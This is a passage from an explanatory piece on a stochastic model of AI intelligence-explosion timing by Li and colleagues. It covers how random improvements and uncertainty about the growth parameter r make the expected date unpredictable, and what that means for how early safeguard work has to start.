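| 0 | 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 5 | 1.2 months | 4.9 months | 2.5 to 8.3 months |
| 10 | 9 days | 39 days | 20 to 65 days |

The top of the range is always 3.3 times the bottom, and the standard deviation is always 37% of the average time left. With improvements of 1%, the standard deviation is only about 4% of the average time left, but that percentage doesn't shrink either. The expected date moves later each day until the next improvement comes, then jumps earlier.

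Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and must be ready in time with 95% probability. Li and colleagues calculate that work must begin while the average wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the worked case the average wait starts at 4.5 months, so even starting immediately would be too late to reach that probability.

However, the date is uncertain because progress is random, not because it accelerates. Suppose software efficiency kept doubling at random times, every 4.5 months on average, without speeding up. The average wait for software to become 1,024 times as efficient would be 45 months, with a standard deviation of 14 months, or 32% of the average. With one doubling to go, the standard deviation would equal the average wait. The timing of exponential growth can therefore be harder to predict than that of an explosion, if progress comes in a few large random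 steps.

The percentage is constant because the model assumes that the wait for an improvement is memoryless, meaning that having already waited three months doesn't make the improvement any more likely to arrive tomorrow. Companies that train and release AI models on a schedule don't work like that, so the date of their next release may be much easier to predict.

A second source of uncertainty is that nobody knows r. Because r could be barely above 1, the average wait is infinite even if an explosion is certain. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that matches a published 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the explosion takes more than five years and a 7.4% chance that it takes more than ten.

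For large t, the probability of waiting more than t months is about 8.67/t, so multiplying t by ten cuts the probability to about a tenth. Waits of 10 to 100 years therefore add about 20 months to the average wait. Waits of 100 to 1,000 years add about another 20 months, as does every tenfold range after that, so the average is infinite.

Half of the waits in this illustration are under a year and a half, so an explosion can come soon even though the average wait is infinite. The average is therefore the wrong number to plan with, and the median or the chance of an explosion before a given date is more useful. Li and colleagues stress that none of these figures is a forecast of real AI development. Better evidence about r could remove the long waits by showing that r is well above 1 or not above 1 at all, but in their model the timing of each improvement would still be random.
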